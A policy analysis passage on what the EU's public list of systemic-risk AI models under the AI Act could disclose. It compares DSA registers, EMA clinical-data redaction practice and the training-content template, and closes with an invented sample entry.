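The DSA requires only a list of the designated platforms, but the Commission publishes much more. Besides the type of service and the dates, the version on its website, which the European Commission last updated on 6 November 2026, has the company's name, the number of monthly users and the main enforcement steps. Several of its practices would suit a list of AI models:

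- The Commission publishes names before it publishes decisions. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the entry is already online although the decision is "not yet available". Eight of the other 28 entries have the same gap, including Pornhub's, which dates from December 2023. The page gives no reason, but arguments over confidential passages are a likely one.
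- A figure can be vague. Booking.com and Pornhub have "above 45" million users, and 45 million is the threshold for designation.
- An entry can contain a disputed figure. Zalando, which sued over its designation, has 74.5 million users in total but only 26.8 million for other sellers' content. The page gives both.
- Old entries stay. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and the entry now records that.

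The page also names every platform that has received a formal request for information, with the date. The Commission refused to do this for AI companies in August 2026. It may have had good reasons, but its practice under the DSA makes it hard to argue that naming a recipient is harmful in itself.

The AI Act's database of high-risk systems will have longer entries. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists 13 items that the provider of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, must supply, except for a web link, which is optional. They include a "basic and concise" description of the system's data and operating logic. The Act doesn't prescribe any fields for the public list of models with systemic risk.

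The database has a non-public section for systems used by police and by migration, asylum and border authorities. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it, and even there providers don't enter the description of data and logic, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Only officials can see registrations of products that a company is still testing in real-world conditions, unless the company agrees to publish them, according to the Commission's *Article 71* page. An unreleased model is in a similar position, so the testing rule is a good precedent for keeping its name off the public list.

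The July 2026 amendments shortened the entry for systems that providers have decided aren't high-risk. Those providers must still name the legal condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The Commission could do the same for contested AI models by publishing the type of argument but not its substance.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has the most experience with commercial secrets. Since October 2016 it has published the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. According to the EMA's *Clinical data publication* page, the company proposes redactions and justifies each one, the agency reviews them, and the company submits a final version for publication. The agency aims to publish within 60 days of the Commission's decision on the medicine. It also publishes reports from withdrawn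 applications.

In the first year the agency accepted 24% of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and these appeared on about 130 of the 1.3 million published pages, or 0.01% (EMA, 2018). If the rejected redactions were spread across pages in the same way, accepting all of them would have affected about 540 pages. Companies therefore proposed more redactions than the agency would accept, but few relative to the number of pages, perhaps because the agency had told them in advance what it would reject.

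Developers could find some support for their worries in the same report. Of the respondents to a survey about the website, 62% worked in the pharmaceutical industry, 14% worked in academia and 8% were patients. Competitors probably read such disclosures more than anyone else.

Drug companies have protection that AI developers lack, though. Every published page carries a watermark forbidding its use in another application to sell a medicine, according to LexBlog. This works because a rival can't sell a new medicine without an application. Nobody has to apply for permission to train a model, so a rival could use a leaked training method without anyone noticing. The EMA's procedure is therefore a better precedent for the AI list than the amount of detail it publishes.

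The work also takes staff. The agency suspended publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines in December 2022. It resumed publication for some new medicines that its experts assessed from September 2023, and widened it in May 2025 (EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025)). The AI Office is short of people too, and could maintain a short entry more easily than a long one.

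### The compromise in the training-content template

The Commission has already balanced secrecy against transparency for general-purpose models, in the template that every provider must use for its public summary of training data. The European Commission chose a different level of detail for each source:

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
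| Smaller public datasets | General description |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of sites, and the top 10% of domain names |
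| User data | Which of the provider's services it came from, and its type |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market, and general information about others |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type (text, for example) that the developer used. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, it must name any dataset above 150 billion tokens. A developer that used 40 datasets of equal size wouldn't have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2.5%. The template forbids splitting a large dataset to get below the threshold.

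Under the 10% rule for websites, a provider has to list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A large company that crawled 2 million domains has to list 200,000. A start-up that crawled the same number would list only 1,000, because start-ups have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The list doesn't have to state how much content came from each site. A small blog would probably be among the 1.8 million domains that the large company can leave out. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell the owners of such sites on request whether they used them.

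Licensed data gets the most protection. The Commission reasoned that rights holders already know about the contracts because they signed them. This is true of a publisher, but a journalist whose newspaper sold its archive may learn nothing from the summary.

The template also doesn't require exact quantities. For text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The provider doesn't have to reveal the mixture of sources, which is probably the most valuable secret about the data.

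The lab in Dublin found no provider that had named specific websites, so providers may not be following these rules. But the template requires every provider to publish its name, the exact names of the model versions and the date of their EU release by the day of release. The Commission would reveal nothing new by copying these facts into an entry, even for a model that only a few customers can buy.

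### What each extra detail would cost

The options below extrapolate from the other registers and aren't the Commission's plans.

Listing a model's provider, product names and release date alongside its name would do the developer almost no harm, because the template already makes them public. Companies that build on models would gain the most, since they could match the product they bought to an entry. A field showing whether a model is listed because of its compute or because the Commission designated it would help outsiders check compute estimates and see how often the Commission acts on its own initiative.

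**Training compute** is a harder choice. An exact figure would let researchers check a developer's estimate against the hardware it is known to own. It would also show whether 10^25 FLOP is still a sensible threshold. But the figure can be combined with other published facts. Suppose the list gives 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the training-content summary gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A rival could divide the compute by six times the number of tokens and find that a conventional model can't have more than about 700 billion parameters:

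4.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^13) = 7 × 10^11

If the list gave only a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the limit on the model's size would be about 1.7 trillion parameters, which would be much less useful to a rival.

A band gives less protection to a developer with unusually efficient methods. If rivals believe the best model on the market took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the list puts it below 10^26, they learn its developer needed less than half the compute they thought. Because of the 30% margin of error, a model near the edge of a band could also be listed in the wrong one.

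The compute figure may also change after the first notification, so it could be wrong by the time the model goes on sale. According to Paul Weiss, developers should notify the Commission of any changes to their estimate once training is complete.

Publishing an entry on the day a model is released, rather than when the developer notifies the Commission, would avoid alerting competitors months early and listing models that never come out. The public would lose those months of warning. The Commission would usually have enough time to prepare the entry, since notification may come before training starts. It could ask the developer for its redactions and reasons straight away, as the EMA does with drug companies, and settle any dispute before the release.

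The Commission could also let developers decide what to redact. Under the DSA, platforms redact their own risk reports and send regulators a complete copy with a reason for each redaction. The Commission warns in its *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* that an unjustified redaction may break the law. Still, the public waits while the regulator decides whether to object, as it did with X's report. Article 52(6) makes the Commission responsible for the list, so the EMA's method of checking before publication fits better.

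The Commission could publish some information after a delay. The EMA lets companies temporarily redact interim results from studies that are still "blinded", meaning that the participants don't know who is getting the medicine (EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance*). The Commission could similarly publish a model's compute figure two years after its release. That would be too late to influence anyone's choice of model, but researchers could compare the figure with their own estimates. If their estimates had been 40% too low on average, they could correct their estimates for newer models. Developers would lose little, though rivals could use a series of old figures to work out how fast a company's methods had improved.

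Delayed publication has a practical problem, because Article 78(2) requires the Commission to delete data it no longer needs. The Commission would have to decide at the start to keep the figure for later publication, and it isn't clear that the Act allows it to keep data for that purpose.

Publishing totals would be the easiest option. The Commission could announce, for example, that it had received 43 notifications, of which 31 concerned listed models, five concerned models it had accepted as exceptions and seven concerned unreleased models. An outsider who had found 33 models above the threshold could then explain why two weren't on the list. The EMA also publishes the share of proposed redactions it accepts. If the Commission did the same for AI developers, outsiders could judge whether it was accepting too many.

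Even totals can reveal something if the numbers are small and change often. If the number of unreleased models rose from six to seven one week after a company opened a large data centre, rivals could guess whose model it was. Updating the totals twice a year would mostly prevent this.

**Access for researchers** would allow the most detailed checks. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to platform data once a national regulator has approved them as independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. With similar access to notifications, researchers could check whether the AI Office treats comparable models alike and publish their conclusions without the confidential figures. Developers would worry about leaks and researchers who later join a competitor.

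The AI Act gives outsiders no right to see developers' notifications. The duty of secrecy in Article 78 leaves the Commission little room to share them with people who aren't helping it apply the Act, so it would probably need the developers' consent or a new law. It could more easily require readers to log in and accept terms of use, as the European Medicines Agency does for its redacted reports, but that only makes sense for information that is already fairly harmless.

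Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code of Practice to include her public taxonomy of developers' judgment calls, which could follow the Code's stages from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would say where each of their choices belongs in it, so that the AI Office could compare companies and notice outliers. She isn't proposing new fields for the Article 52(6) list, but an entry could link to the result. Developers would reveal their reasoning about safety, which is less valuable to rivals than a training method, though they might answer in boilerplate.

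### A sample entry

Suppose the invented company Saltmarsh AI notifies the Commission in January 2027 about a model called Dunlin 2, which goes on sale in the EU in September. The Commission could publish an entry in any of these versions:

| Field | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dunlin 2 | Dunlin 2 | Dunlin 2 |
| Provider | – | Saltmarsh AI | Saltmarsh AI |
| Names on the EU market | – | Dunlin 2, Dunlin 2 Pro | Dunlin 2, Dunlin 2 Pro |
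| EU release | – | 8 September 2027 | 8 September 2027 |
| Reason for listing | – | Compute above 10^25 FLOP | Compute above 10^25 FLOP; provider's objection rejected on 3 June 2027 |
| Documents | – | Links to the training-content summary and the summary of the Model Report | The same links |
| Training compute | – | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from hardware |
| Notification | – | – | 14 January 2027 |
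| Enforcement | – | – | Request for information, 20 October 2027 |

Only the model's name is required. The law also supports publishing most of the middle version, because the provider, product names, release date and documents are already public. Stating the reason for listing would reveal only that compute was above the threshold, which readers would usually assume.

The case for publishing the upper end of the compute band is less certain. Under the Code of Practice, companies that build on a model don't get even a rough compute figure, so Saltmarsh could argue that the public shouldn't get more than its own customers do. The Commission could safely publish the upper end if Saltmarsh agreed or had already published a figure. Otherwise, the Commission should hear Saltmarsh first and give it time to go to court.

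Under current law, the Commission can't publish the exact figure while the figure is recent and secret, unless the Commission can show an overriding public interest. Stating that Saltmarsh used the hardware method is harmless as long as the entry leaves out the number of chips and the length of the training run.

After a model's release, the Commission should be able to publish the notification date and the fact that it rejected a developer's objection. Saltmarsh might be embarrassed if the public learned it had argued that its flagship model was mediocre, but that wouldn't reveal a trade secret. The arguments themselves would stay confidential if they described its training methods.

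The Commission can probably also publish enforcement steps, as it does for platforms, but it may withhold a step that would damage an investigation. Article 52 does not require it to include these steps or the notification date, so a list with both would depend on the Commission choosing to publish them.
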